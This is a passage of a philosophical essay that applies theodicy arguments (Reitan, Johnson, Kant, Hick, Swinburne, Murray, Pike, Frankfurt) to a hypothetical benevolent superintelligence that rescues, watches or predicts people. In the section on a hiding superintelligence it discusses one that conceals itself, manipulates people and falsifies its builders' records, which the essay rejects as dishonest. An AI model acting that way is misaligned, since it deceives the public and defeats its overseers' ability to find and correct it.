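The Principle of Efficacious Freedom forbids taking away all of people's power to act effectively in an area where their natural abilities and the laws of physics would otherwise give them that power. A paralysed man lacks the ability to train for a marathon, whereas a prisoner whose guards watch him day and night has the ability to kill but no chance to use it. Reitan thinks treating everyone like that prisoner would violate our humanity, because even people who never wanted to kill would no longer be avoiding murder by their own choice. The principle therefore forbids God from preventing every horror.

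The Non-Arbitrariness Principle requires treating relevantly similar cases alike, which rules out a God who prevents only some horrors of a given kind. People can give to some beggars and not others without breaking this rule, because they run out of money, and that makes a relevant difference between the first beggar and the last. An unlimited agent never runs out, so if it saved one child and left another in a similar situation, nothing about itself or the children would explain the difference. It must therefore stop every horror of a given kind or none, and since the principle about freedom forbids stopping all of them, it must stop none.

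This argument turns the rescuer's power to help without sacrifice into a reason for doing nothing. But it leads to a strange result at the pond. The rescuer should pull Ella out, because she fell in by accident and neither principle protects accidents, but it should leave Max, a few feet away in the same water, because somebody put him there on purpose.

The reason for the principle about freedom is also weak. A woman who doesn't want to drown anyone refrains for that reason, and a rescuer that would have stopped her plays no part in it, just as the lock played no part in Persson and Savulescu's man staying in the room. The Non-Arbitrariness Principle doesn't rule out a general policy either, since a rescuer that stopped every killing and no insults would treat like cases alike.

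Reitan himself raises the most serious obstacle to applying his theodicy to a superintelligence. He considers the objection that the duty to respect people's freedom must give way when respecting it would allow too much horror. For human beings, he thinks, it may well give way. We disrespect people if we fail to meet their crucial needs when we are among the few who can do so with little or no sacrifice, and meeting those needs may require limiting somebody else's freedom. God never faces this conflict, because he can make good any suffering after death, even that of the Holocaust's victims. So only God might have an absolute duty not to interfere. A superintelligence can't give Max his life back. By Reitan's reasoning, it is in the position of a human rescuer, and it could hardly be better placed to help.

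### God's Prime Directive

Johnson (2022) considers a simpler rule in *God's Prime Directive*. In *Star Trek*, the Prime Directive forbids starship crews to interfere with less advanced civilisations, even to stop slavery or genocide. Johnson grants that God could exist alongside all the evil in our world if he followed an equally absolute rule against interfering with people's free actions. The rule would forbid God even to give a murderer a flat tyre or the young Hitler a heart attack. Johnson thinks it has to be absolute, because a God who stepped in now and then would have to explain why he hadn't stepped in at the Holocaust.

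It is hard to find a reason for God to adopt this rule against interfering. A starship captain can say that he doesn't know what his interference would lead to, but an all-knowing God can't, and a superintelligence can hardly say it about rescuing a child from a pond. The value of free will isn't a good enough reason, since anyone who valued it would stop people from destroying one another's. Johnson says that refusing ever to restrict free will because we value it is like advocating anarchy because we value liberty. Elif Nur Balci suggests that God doesn't interfere so that he can justly reward and punish people for what they do. But Johnson argues that no decent person would allow a murder in order to punish it.

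The reason he finds defensible is that free will might be so fragile that any divine interference, even with the effects of a choice, would destroy it. He isn't sure this is true. Governments interfere with people's choices all the time without destroying free will, though their power is limited.

Even so, Johnson concludes that the defense is possible but not viable, because believers can't accept it. Under the directive, God could not speak to prophets, perform most miracles, answer most prayers or guarantee how history turns out. Anyone who adopted this story to reconcile God with evil would have to abandon much of what they believe about God.

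A superintelligence has no scripture to contradict, so this objection doesn't carry over, but the directive would leave it almost nothing to do. If a flat tyre is too much interference, then so is curing a dictator, predicting a flood or advising a farmer when to sow, since each affects what people do and whether they succeed. Johnson says God couldn't even change the weather. An agent that followed the directive might have to leave Ella in the pond too, because her life will affect what other people can do. It couldn't also be the benevolent helper that makes a superintelligence worth having.

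### Defending Max

Both proposals conflict with the ordinary view of defending other people. A stranger who sees the uncle drowning Max may drag him off, and may hurt him if nothing gentler would work. The force has to be necessary and in proportion to the threat, so no one may shoot a man for insulting a child. Within these limits, the stranger doesn't wrong the uncle, who has no claim to be left alone while he drowns his nephew. So if a superintelligence may not stop the uncle, the reason must be some difference between it and the stranger.

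Pacifists reject this view of force. As Reitan explains, a Christian pacifist might hold that the duty to avoid violence has no exceptions, while the duty to do good leaves room for choice. Such a person could refuse to use force against the uncle but would still have to shout for help. But a superintelligence would rarely need violence. In this case, it could have warned Max's mother an hour earlier.

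Reitan explains why God in particular might have to stay out by drawing on the French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought that God must withdraw from creatures for them to exist as independent beings. On that view, any divine intrusion into someone's will might itself be a kind of violence. But people existed independently before anyone built a superintelligence, so they don't need it to withdraw in order to exist as independent beings. They might come to depend on it too much, which is a reason to limit some kinds of help, but letting Max drown wouldn't protect his independence.

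The ordinary view permits defending Max, and Singer's principle requires it when the defender has nothing to lose. A human stranger might be excused for not stepping in out of fear of the uncle, but a rescuer who risks nothing doesn't have that excuse.

### Protecting people and then stopping

Suppose a superintelligence has guarded every pond for thirty years and then stops. Ella slips into one that week and drowns. Whether the superintelligence killed her or let her die depends on how we classify the withdrawal of protection. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, proposes that stopping merely allows harm if the agent provided the protection and the protection either needs more effort from the agent or hasn't yet begun to work. Otherwise, stopping does harm.

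He imagines a person who leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. An enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, because the net wasn't the enemy's. If the firefighter moves the net to catch five other people, he lets the jumper die, since he provided it and nobody had landed in it yet.

By this test, a superintelligence that has been pulling children out of the water one at a time lets Ella die if it stops before rescuing her, because each rescue takes fresh effort. If it has put up fences that stand without its help, and it removes a fence while Ella is leaning on it over deep water, it kills her. If it removes all the fences at night, when no child is near them, the test seems to count this as allowing harm. That is too lenient, because the superintelligence knows that children will come in the morning.

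The test also distinguishes the superintelligence from anyone else who might switch it off. A hacker who did so would be like the enemy with the net. The company that built it could claim the protection as its own, but Woollard thinks the way the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that people haven't settled yet. Matthew Hanser, who puts removing protection in a category of its own, thinks it is worse than allowing harm when the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. If taxpayers had paid for the guard on the ponds, shutting it down would be harder to excuse.

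After thirty years of protection, the towns around the ponds would also have dismissed their lifeguards and let their fences rot, and many parents would have stopped teaching their children to swim. The superintelligence would be partly responsible for this, even though it meant well. In an example from Jason Hanna, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and in the afternoon she can still warn the man who will drink from it. Normally one should save five people rather than one, but Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five others from drowning instead. He thinks failing to prevent a death that her own earlier act will cause is worse than merely letting someone die. He doesn't think it is as bad as killing, since she may not drive over an unconscious stranger to deliver the warning in time. A superintelligence that left the towns without notice would be closer to the poisoner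 than to a passer-by who never helped anyone.

These categories matter to people largely because they affect how much someone must sacrifice for others. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think an agent must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier to it, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm. For an agent that sacrifices nothing, all three requirements are equally easy to meet. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome on one occasion could matter more than the whole of a life. So even if stopping only allowed Ella's death, the superintelligence would need a reason to stop. The people it protects could give it one by asking to look after the ponds themselves. It would then have to keep pulling children out until those people had rebuilt the fences, hired lifeguards and taught their children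 to swim.

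## Kant's visible God: whether being watched spoils moral choice

An uncle who knows that something guards the pond may leave his nephew alone only for that reason. Immanuel Kant thought such conduct has no moral worth. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that human reason can't prove God's existence, and he admitted that nature seems to have treated us like a stepmother by withholding an answer we need so badly. If we had a proof, he wrote, God and eternity "with their awful majesty" would stand unceasingly before our eyes, since what we can prove perfectly is as certain to us as what we see.

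Kant had no doubt that people would stop breaking the moral law if God were in plain view, but he thought they would obey for the wrong reasons. Now, our sense of duty has to struggle against our inclinations, and by struggling, and sometimes losing, we slowly gain moral strength. If we could see God, an outside incentive to obey would always be present, and reason would not need to gather strength of its own. People would do most right actions from fear, a few from hope and none from duty. As long as human nature stayed the same, life would be like a puppet show, with lifeless figures making all the right gestures.

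Suppose a taxi driver called Leon finds an envelope on his back seat with £900 in it and an old man's address on the front. No other person knows it is there. Kant would say that returning the money has moral worth if Leon does it because the money isn't his, but not if he does it because a superintelligence saw him open the envelope and will tell the police, even though the old man gets his £900 either way. Kant's argument seems to give a superintelligence a reason to stay out of sight and tolerate some thefts, so that people can be honest for reasons other than self-interest.

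### Hick's distance and Swinburne's nursery

John Hick made a similar thought central to his theodicy. Davies (1992), in *The Problem of Evil*, quotes his explanation. If God had created people in his immediate presence, they would have been unavoidably conscious of his glory and power. They would have had no independence from him and could not have freely chosen to turn to him. God therefore placed them in a universe with its own structures and laws, where his existence is not overwhelmingly evident. Hick calls this epistemic distance. Kant worried about the worth of right actions, but Hick was mainly concerned with people's freedom to come to God, so his reason for epistemic distance doesn't apply to a superintelligence that doesn't want anyone to worship it.

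Swinburne argues that every serious choice between right and wrong requires temptation. He compares someone deeply aware of God to a child in the nursery who knows her mother is watching from the door. The child wants her mother's approval more than she wants to hit her brother, so she is not really tempted. Adults also want good people to like them, and they care about their own future. If they were sure that a good God was watching and might not give the wicked a happy afterlife, these two desires would usually outweigh any desire to do wrong.

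God could restore the temptation by making people more spiteful or less keen to be loved, but Swinburne thinks that would be bad for them. He also thinks there would be something deeply wrong with a person who didn't mind whether God liked him. So God faces what Swinburne calls a "logical straitjacket", in which giving people some good things prevents him from giving them others. Doubt about God eases this conflict by leaving room for temptation, just as a child who isn't sure that her mother is at the door may think she can get away with hitting her brother.

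The nursery is an odd example of the value of being unobserved, since hardly any mother would stay away from the door so that her daughter could face a serious choice about whether to hit another child. She would look in often at first and less often as the children grew. Swinburne agrees that threats and rewards are useful to beginners, and quotes a saint who distinguished slaves, who behave well out of fear, and hired men, who do it for pay, from sons, who simply hate evil. Kant too allows that an uncultivated mind may need the fear of loss as "leading-strings" before it can respond to duty. If they are right, a period of supervision can lead to real virtue, and the danger is supervision that never ends.

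Swinburne finds support in the parable of the sheep and the goats. At the Last Judgement, the king rewards those who fed the hungry and punishes those who didn't, and neither group had known that they were meeting the king in the hungry. The goats' amazement suggests that they would have fed him if they had known. Because neither group knew, their choices showed who cared about hungry people, but some people went hungry who would otherwise have eaten. The old man in Leon's taxi is in the same position as the hungry, and he would presumably rather get his £900 back from a frightened driver than have Leon freely choose to keep it.

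### When a threat is coercive

The philosopher Michael Murray gave the argument a more exact form in a 1993 paper, "Coercion and the Hiddenness of God." He uses the example of a mugger who pushes a gun into my back and demands my wallet. I hand it over, and nobody credits me with generosity. In a later version, quoted in Lovering's *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (2004), Murray says that a threat coerces someone into an act when it creates a desire so strong that the person can't reasonably choose anything else. He thinks plain knowledge of heaven and hell would coerce many people in this way, though not necessarily all. They would no longer be choosing between good and evil, and so could not form characters for which they were responsible.

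Spiegel (2024), in *Divine Hiddenness*, a recorded lecture, sets out the three things that determine how much a threat compels:

- its strength, which is how harmful the person takes the consequences to be;
- its imminence, which is how far the person expects them to follow, and which depends on how probable they are, how soon they would come and how clear it is that the threat is real;
- the person's wantonness, which is how far he or she disregards danger.

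A threat compels more when it is stronger or more imminent, and less when the person threatened is wanton, meaning careless of their own welfare. Murray then asks which of these God could adjust. Hell is the strongest possible threat. God would not make people wanton, because it is good for them to care about their own welfare. Scripture, as Murray reads it, makes the punishment of the wicked certain. The punishment comes only after death, which weakens the compulsion a little. That leaves the clarity of the threat, which God reduces by hiding. *One Kind of Response to Divine Hiddenness* (2013), a post on a university course blog, quotes Murray's conclusion that the "epistemic ambiguity" of the threat is what we call the problem of God's hiddenness.

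Suppose that a superintelligence reports thefts to the police. Its threat differs from the mugger's and from God's on nearly every count.

| Threat | Strength | How soon | How probable | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mugger's gun | Death | At once | Quite likely | Plain |
| Hell, if God were visible | Endless suffering | After death | Certain | Plain |
| Hell, with God hidden | Endless suffering | After death | Certain | Doubtful |
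| A report to the police | A fine, or a spell in prison | Within days | Nearly certain | Plain |

Murray's God has to make the threat unclear because he can't make it mild, but a superintelligence can. If the only consequence of keeping the envelope were a phone call asking Leon to return it, keeping it would be rather pointless, but fear wouldn't have made honesty his only reasonable option. He could still feel sorry for the old man and return the envelope before anyone called, or he could keep it and hope the call never came.

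Rewards raise the same difficulty, since Murray counts the fear of missing a very great good as a form of compulsion. A superintelligence that cured diseases and decided who got the best housing could give enormous rewards. If people believed that it gave more to the honest, Leon might return the money for the sake of his daughter's operation. The superintelligence could avoid this by helping people whatever they have done, just as most hospitals already treat thieves. Heaven can't work like that on the traditional account Murray defends.

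### Schellenberg's objection, and believers who sin

The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg treats God's hiddenness as evidence that there is no God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God*, he argues that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with anyone capable of one. He adds that nobody can begin such a relationship without believing that God exists, and that some people who don't resist God still don't believe in him. If Kant and Murray were right, God could love these people and still hide from them for their own good.

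But Schellenberg claims only that God would give everyone evidence that made his existence probable. That is much weaker evidence than we would have if God stood unceasingly before our eyes, as Kant feared. Swinburne answers that even a moderate belief in God can upset the balance between good desires and temptation in people whose good desires are strong. He may be right, but he also says that a desire influences us less when we doubt whether an act will satisfy it, so for most people some temptation would remain.

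Schellenberg also thinks that people who knew God would be better for it. They could draw on the relationship to overcome their faults, and would be more likely to copy the love they received. Kant considers only fear, hope and duty as motives, but people also behave well near someone they admire because they come to care about what that person cares about. A driver who returns an envelope because his honest grandmother taught him to think about the owner isn't her puppet, even if she is sitting beside him.

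Lovering argues that God's hiding defeats its own purpose, because some people conclude, through no fault of their own, that there is no God and therefore no right or wrong. People who think nothing is right can't intend to do right, so they can't develop the moral character that Murray wanted to protect. Spiegel replies that God could have given everyone a conscience that lets them know the basic difference between right and wrong. Few people would think that right and wrong depend on whether a superintelligence exists, so hiding one would not take that knowledge from people.

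Firm believers also do wrong. For centuries most Europeans seem to have had little doubt about God or hell, yet they robbed, tortured and murdered one another. Swinburne discusses St Paul, who complained that he did the evil he did not want to do. He suspects that Paul could commit only minor, impulsive sins because his belief was too strong for a deliberate grave one. Swinburne's explanation is hard to extend to crusaders who massacred townspeople and then gave thanks in church. Perhaps they had persuaded themselves that God approved, or put off thinking about hell until they were old. But if people can do that while feeling sure of God, certainty leaves far more room for serious wrongdoing than Kant supposed.

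Swinburne's reading of Genesis suggests why. God himself told Adam and Eve not to eat the fruit, and they ate it anyway. Swinburne explains that the serpent persuaded Eve that God was weak, and that Adam afterwards thought he could escape by hiding among the trees. Neither doubted that God existed, but they were mistaken about what he could see and what he would do.

### Existing, watching and acting

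A believer in Kant's visible God learns all at once that God exists, sees everything and will judge. Someone could learn about a superintelligence one fact at a time, and each fact would affect Leon differently.

Knowing only that the superintelligence exists gives Leon no reason either to return the envelope or to keep it. He could still stop thinking for himself about hard questions because something cleverer was available. In a passage that Davies quotes, Swinburne has a similar worry about a God who told people the consequences of their actions, since he would be "far too close" for them to work things out for themselves. But asking for too much advice is different from behaving well out of fear, and Leon doesn't need advice to know whose money it is.

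Suppose Leon also knows that the superintelligence watches him, but is sure that it will never tell anyone or act on what it sees. Dougherty and Parker (2015), in *Hiddenness of God*, report the view that people who are certain God is "looking over their shoulder" might lack the motives that the best moral actions need. If the watcher does nothing, the only new motive is the wish for its good opinion. The child in Swinburne's nursery has a strong wish for her mother's good opinion because she loves her and depends on her. Leon may feel no more ashamed in front of a superintelligence than in front of his dashboard. If it talked to him every evening and he had grown fond of it, he would be more like the child.

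Kant's worry applies most directly when a person knows that the superintelligence will act. Kant describes people who keep the letter of the law for their own advantage and imagine that it comes with "a sort of police machinery" that responds to what they do, whatever their motive. He thought they would hate the law, or at least despise it, while obeying it. A superintelligence that reported every theft would be machinery of this sort. People who had never cared about the owner of a lost envelope could return it just to avoid being reported.

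Even so, Kant goes too far in saying that nobody would act from duty. If Leon turns his taxi round without a thought of the police, the watcher plays no more part in his choice than the lock did in Persson and Savulescu's example. He does lose a way of finding out whether he would have been so quick without the watcher, and both he and the old man may wonder about it afterwards. Kant's own example of pure virtue is a man who refuses to slander an innocent woman although his friends, his family and his prince all threaten him. We can see that duty moved him because every threat gave him a reason to slander her. We can't see that in an honest man whom the police would have caught if he had been dishonest, though he may be just as good.

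### What cameras and pictures of eyes do

Evidence from human surveillance also suggests that the prospect of someone acting on what they see matters more than being seen. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza et al., 2019) combined 76 evaluations of public cameras. Each compared crime before and after installation in an area that got cameras and in a similar area that didn't. Crime fell by about 13 percent in the areas with cameras relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes did better when staff actively monitored the cameras.

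Most offenders carried on, including most of the violent ones, which shows that possible observation has little influence when detection is uncertain and punishment slow. This doesn't refute Kant, because a thief may reasonably bet that nobody is looking at the screen, and that bet would be hopeless against a superintelligence that always looked.

A picture of eyes is close to a watcher who never intervenes. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) carried out two meta-analyses, which are statistical combinations of earlier studies, on whether such pictures make people more generous. They found no effect on how much people gave (26 experiments) or on whether they gave anything (27 experiments). Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) combined 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as dropping litter, and found that pictures of eyes reduced it by about 35 percent. Perhaps eyes remind people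 of a rule they already accept, which would explain why they discourage littering without making people more generous. The experiments on antisocial behaviour are too few and too varied for much confidence, and the offences were mostly petty.

None of these studies measured motives, which are what Kant cared about. A 13 percent fall in crime looks the same whether cameras frightened thieves or made them think about the owners of the cars. To test his claim, researchers would need to study how people behave after a long period of reliable surveillance ends. If he is right, they should behave worse than people who were never watched that way.

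### A superintelligence that hides

If being known spoils moral choice, a superintelligence could protect choice by keeping itself secret. The American writer Steve Randy Waldman imagines a hidden superintelligence in a blog essay, *Alignment is the problem of God's love* (2023). He thinks people would resent being subject to a greater intelligence they couldn't understand, so a wise one might hide its influence, or even its existence, to spare their pride and dignity. It might leave them free will, or it might effortlessly manipulate them and leave only the illusion of free will. Waldman asks why we should assume this hasn't already happened, since the fossil record, and theodicy itself, could be part of a cover story arranged for our benefit. He leaves open whether we should regard such a being as a quiet shepherd or condemn it as "a wicked deceiver."

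In the two possibilities Waldman mentions, Leon's honesty would have its full moral worth if a hidden superintelligence left him alone, and none if it had secretly caused his decision. Leon cannot tell which has happened because the superintelligence is hidden. Hiding can therefore protect his motives from fear only by leaving his mind exposed to interference he could never detect or object to.

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, applies Hick to AI in *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (2025). She worries that even a perfectly good superintelligence might rob life of meaning by deciding everything for us. She explains Hick's epistemic distance as the idea that God stays out of human affairs to a degree so that people can develop their own agency, and suggests that perhaps an AI should do the same. But Hick's term is about how evident God is, not how much he does.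 A superintelligence could run every government without anyone knowing it existed, or make no decisions for anyone while everybody knew about it. So Samuel's worry is a reason for it to stay out of decisions, but not to hide.

The story she opens with supports this. In the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about a point of law and calls on heaven to prove him right. A carob tree uproots itself, a stream runs backwards, the walls of the study hall begin to cave in, and a voice from heaven says he is correct. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority overrules Rabbi Eliezer. The sages still made up their own minds, even though God had made himself evident to them.

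Hiding would also limit how many people the superintelligence could protect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Travis Dumsday argues that if God has a good reason to permit unbelief, he also has a good reason not to systematically prevent or undo the results of wrongdoing, because doing so would make his existence too clear. A hidden superintelligence would likewise have to let some attacks succeed, since people would notice if all of them failed. The victims would suffer to keep other people's motives pure, and they would get no explanation. Some philosophers hold that if God had reasons for our suffering that we couldn't grasp, he would at least assure us clearly that he loved us and had a reason. A superintelligence that kept its existence secret couldn't offer even that assurance.

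A superintelligence also couldn't hide honestly, as God can. God can hide merely by not showing himself, and Swinburne thinks this leaves people the great good of searching for him together. But a superintelligence's builders would have records of buying its chips and electricity. To stay hidden, it would have to falsify those records and mislead anyone who came looking, which would break Swinburne's Principle of Honesty. The search would then be no good to anyone, because the superintelligence would have arranged for it to fail.

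A superintelligence could hold back without deceiving anyone. It could announce that it exists, that it stops serious violence, and that it doesn't look inside taxis or follow up lost envelopes, and then keep to this. Leon would know that nobody was watching when he found the £900. Some drivers would keep the money and some old men would go without it, but that is a much smaller loss than the assaults a secret guardian would have to allow.

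## The near-perfect predictor: whether foreseen choices are still free

A superintelligence that never looked inside Leon's taxi might still know, from the rest of his life, what he would do with the envelope. Many people feel that if somebody already knows what I will choose, I am not really choosing. If they are right, the freedom argument gives an agent with good enough foresight no reason to let people choose wrongly, because the choices it foresees are not free.

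Marcus is a clerk in a council housing office. Elena, one of the tenants, has left a violent husband, and only the office knows her new address. On Monday the husband offers Marcus £5,000 for it. Marcus has debts, and he gives himself until Friday evening to decide. A superintelligence has predicted his choices for years and has been right 99.5 percent of the time. On Thursday it predicts that he will send the address.

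### Pike's argument about God

The sixth-century philosopher Boethius worried that if God knows everything in advance, nobody acts freely. Pike (1965), in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action*, argued that Boethius was right to be suspicious but had not identified every part of the problem. Suppose that on Thursday God believes that Marcus will send the address on Friday, and that God cannot be mistaken. To be able to refrain on Friday, Marcus would need at least one of three powers that nobody has: to make God's belief false, to make it the case that God never held that belief, or to make it the case that God never existed.

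The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out the reasoning in detail. Here it is, slightly shortened and applied to Marcus.

1. On Thursday, God infallibly believed that Marcus would send the address.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what happened in the past.
3. Necessarily, if God believed that Marcus would send it, he will.
4. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and that fact guarantees another, nobody can do anything about the other.
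5. So Marcus cannot do otherwise than send it.
6. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
7. So Marcus does not send it freely.

Philosophers agree that the conclusion follows, so anyone who believes in both an infallible God and libertarian free will has to reject a premise. Some say that on Thursday there is no truth about what Marcus will do, and so nothing for God to believe. Boethius held that God is outside time and sees all of history at once, so God's beliefs don't occur on Thursday or any other day. But Marcus seems no more able to change what God knows timelessly than to change the past. Van Inwagen adds that a timeless God could have a prediction carved on a stone slab, which would exist in time.

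The fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham denied that everything about the past is beyond our power, because some facts that seem to be about the past are partly about the future. Swinburne gives the example of *The Times* predicting the winner of tomorrow's Derby. Which horse it predicts is a fact about today alone, but whether the prediction is correct depends partly on the race. Ockham's followers think God's beliefs about our free choices likewise depend partly on what we choose. Swinburne replies that what happens tomorrow can settle whether today's belief is true, but not what the belief is.

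Another reply goes back to the early Christian writer Origen, who said that God knows things because they are going to happen, not the other way round. If Marcus's choice explains God's belief, perhaps the belief doesn't restrict the choice. The philosopher Patrick Todd tests this by imagining that God punishes someone before the act. If God punished Marcus on Wednesday for what he would do on Friday, the punishment would depend on his choice just as the belief does, yet by Friday it would surely be too late for him to avoid the act.

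Molinists explain how God could know what people will freely do, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their explanation doesn't imply that any step of the argument is false. Linda Zagzebski (2025) argues in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism* that the argument contains a deeper mistake, because the idea that the past has a special necessity is incoherent, or at least confused.

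Swinburne thinks Pike's argument succeeds, and gives up infallible foreknowledge rather than freedom. If Marcus is free on Friday, he has the power to make any earlier belief about his choice false, even if he never uses that power. So not even God can have a belief about Marcus's choice that is bound to be true. Swinburne doesn't count this as a defect in God, because he takes omniscience to be knowledge of everything it is logically possible to know, and God himself chose to make people whose choices nothing settles in advance. Other philosophers share this position, which is called open theism.

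### A predictor that could be wrong

Pike's argument does not apply to the superintelligence, because the superintelligence's belief doesn't guarantee what Marcus will do. The belief it formed on Thursday is as much a part of the past as God's would be, but Marcus can make it false on Friday by shutting his laptop and going to bed, without any power over Thursday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about someone who knows from good evidence when classes will begin at her university, even though the university could still have changed the date.

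An infallible predictor, in Pike's sense, is one that could not be wrong, which is a much stronger condition than having been right every time so far. A superintelligence that had never made a mistake about Marcus would still be fallible if its method could produce one.

A choice can also be open even when there is good evidence of what it will be. Swinburne's *In Defence of Open Theism* (2017) accepts that evidence could make a claim about the future 99.99 percent probable even in a world that is not deterministic. A God without foreknowledge could therefore make excellent predictions of people's choices, so the objection that he could only guess at them is too strong. Similarly, a wife can know that her husband will order the fish again without making him do it.

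Whatever makes the predictions so good could threaten Marcus's freedom. If they are good because earlier causes settle everything he does, he has no libertarian free will, and he would have none even if nobody predicted anything. So it matters how much of his life earlier causes must settle for the superintelligence to be right so often.

### What 99.5 percent accuracy allows

Suppose Marcus makes 1,000 choices in a month. His character settles 990 of them, such as whether to feed his dog and whether to steal from a blind neighbour. The other 10 are evenly balanced, so that nothing before the choice makes one option more likely than the other. The best possible predictor gets all 990 right and, on average, half of the 10, for a score of 995, or 99.5 percent, even though Marcus has made 10 choices with libertarian freedom. The score would vary with luck, but about 98 times in 100 it would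 be between 992 and 998.

Accuracy of 99.5 percent is therefore compatible with libertarian free will, but it doesn't show that anyone has it. The superintelligence might also get five of the 1,000 choices wrong if all of them were determined and it lacked some of the relevant information.

The figure limits how many choices can be evenly balanced. It places a looser limit on choices that are open but lopsided, such as those of someone who will probably give in to a strong temptation but could still resist it. If the superintelligence always predicts the likelier option and makes no other mistakes, the figure permits five errors in 1,000 choices, which allows the following.

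| Chance of the likelier option | Choices in 1,000 that could be open in this way |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 |
| 75 percent | 20 |
| 90 percent | 50 |
| 99 percent | 500 |
| 99.5 percent | 1,000 |

In the last row every choice is open, but only barely. Fischer found it curious that so much should depend on whether the probability is 99 percent or 100, and a libertarian who relied on that row would have to say that so much does depend on it. Most libertarians would probably prefer to say that a few choices matter most.

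The American libertarian Robert Kane has a theory of this kind. He thinks that people form their own characters through "self-forming actions", which happen when they are torn between two ideas of what to do or become. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to choose between stopping to get help and protecting her career. Nothing determines in advance which she will do. Most of our actions simply express the character we already have, but Kane thinks we can be responsible for these too, because we helped to form that character.

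If Marcus's 10 balanced choices are self-forming, the superintelligence's record is about what Kane would expect. But Kane's view also implies that predictions should get much less accurate the further ahead they are made. If 10 balanced choices shaped the man Marcus became, there were 1,024 ways they could have gone, and a predictor that began when he was a child would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Correctly predicting on Thursday what Marcus will do on Friday is therefore not strong evidence that he never formed himself in Kane's sense, but correctly predicting when he was five what he would do about Elena's address at forty would be.

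### How well AI predicts people now

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), they took the language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on people's behaviour in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then predicted people's behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, including on tasks it had not been trained on.

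Centaur, a model that predicts human choices, is far from near-perfect on the two-step task, a laboratory game in which people learn which pairs of choices tend to earn rewards. Researchers score such models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what the person did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's average on this task as 0.51. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, Centaur typically gave about 60 percent to the option people took. A model that gave 99.5 percent to that option every time would score about 0.005. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that much smaller models also scored about 0.5, close to Centaur, on another game of learning from rewards. The similar scores may be because people's choices in such games are partly random, or because all the models lack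 the same information.

These scores can't be compared directly with the superintelligence's 99.5 percent. Experimenters design the games to keep people in doubt, whereas most of what Marcus does in a month would not surprise anyone who knew him.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also had Centaur perform tasks itself, as if it were a participant. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur was less accurate than people, and much more often stuck to an old rule or abandoned the right one. A model built for that test also predicted people better than Centaur did. Centaur predicted well on tasks from its training, but it still had trouble behaving like a person. This is a serious weakness in a predictor that has to look several days ahead, because to work out on Monday what Marcus will do on Friday,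 it must generate the steps in between, and it can't correct itself after each one.

Other critics object that predicting behavior doesn't explain it, which is the subject of *Not Even Wrong* (2025). *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that Centaur gives humanlike answers without the planning mechanism that theories of human learning assume. If so, even a far more accurate successor might show only that Marcus's choices follow patterns. A libertarian can accept that, since people with settled characters behave in regular ways.

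### Telling Marcus the prediction

Suppose the superintelligence tells Marcus on Thursday that he is going to sell Elena's address. He may be so disgusted that he doesn't. If he is determined to prove it wrong, no prediction it announces can be right, because he will refuse if it says he will sell the address and sell it if it says he won't. The superintelligence could still write the correct prediction in a sealed envelope, but telling him would make the prediction wrong.

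This doesn't prove that Marcus has libertarian free will. An engineer could wire a lamp to go on whenever somebody typed "off" and off whenever somebody typed "on", and no announced prediction about that lamp would be right either. The lamp's behavior is still fully determined, and the announcement is one of its causes.

An infallible announcement is stranger. If the words on van Inwagen's slab cannot be false, Marcus could read that he will send the address on Friday and be unable to refrain, though nothing visible would be forcing him to send it. The Gospels contain a case of this kind, in which Jesus tells Peter that he will deny him three times before morning, and Peter does so despite the warning.

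Marcus might also treat a fallible prediction as an excuse to stop struggling, because the matter seems decided. The superintelligence would have to consider this before telling him. But if it cares about Elena, it wants its prediction to be wrong, and telling Marcus is one way to make it wrong while leaving the decision to him.

### An intervener who never has to act

The last step of Pike's argument relies on the principle that people who cannot do otherwise are not free. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked a version of this principle, which says that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his counterexample, a neurosurgeon called Black wants Smith dead and knows that Mary Jones hates Smith too. Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain that will make her decide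 to kill Smith if she is about to decide not to. The device never intervenes, because she decides to kill him on her own. She could not have done otherwise, but she seems fully responsible.

The same reasoning can defend freedom against foreknowledge. Augustine held that God's foreknowledge of a man's sin doesn't cause him to sin. In Frankfurt's phrase, God's knowledge, like Black's device, "played no role at all" in what the person did. So Marcus might still send the address freely, even if he could not do otherwise than God foresaw. Some libertarians accept this and say that freedom depends on whether the choice begins with Marcus. Others reply that Jones did have a small alternative, since she could have shown the sign that would have set off the device.

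A stronger objection concerns the early sign Black needs to predict what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees her decision, then something had already determined it, and a libertarian will deny that she is responsible. If it doesn't, she can still decide otherwise after Black has chosen to leave her alone.

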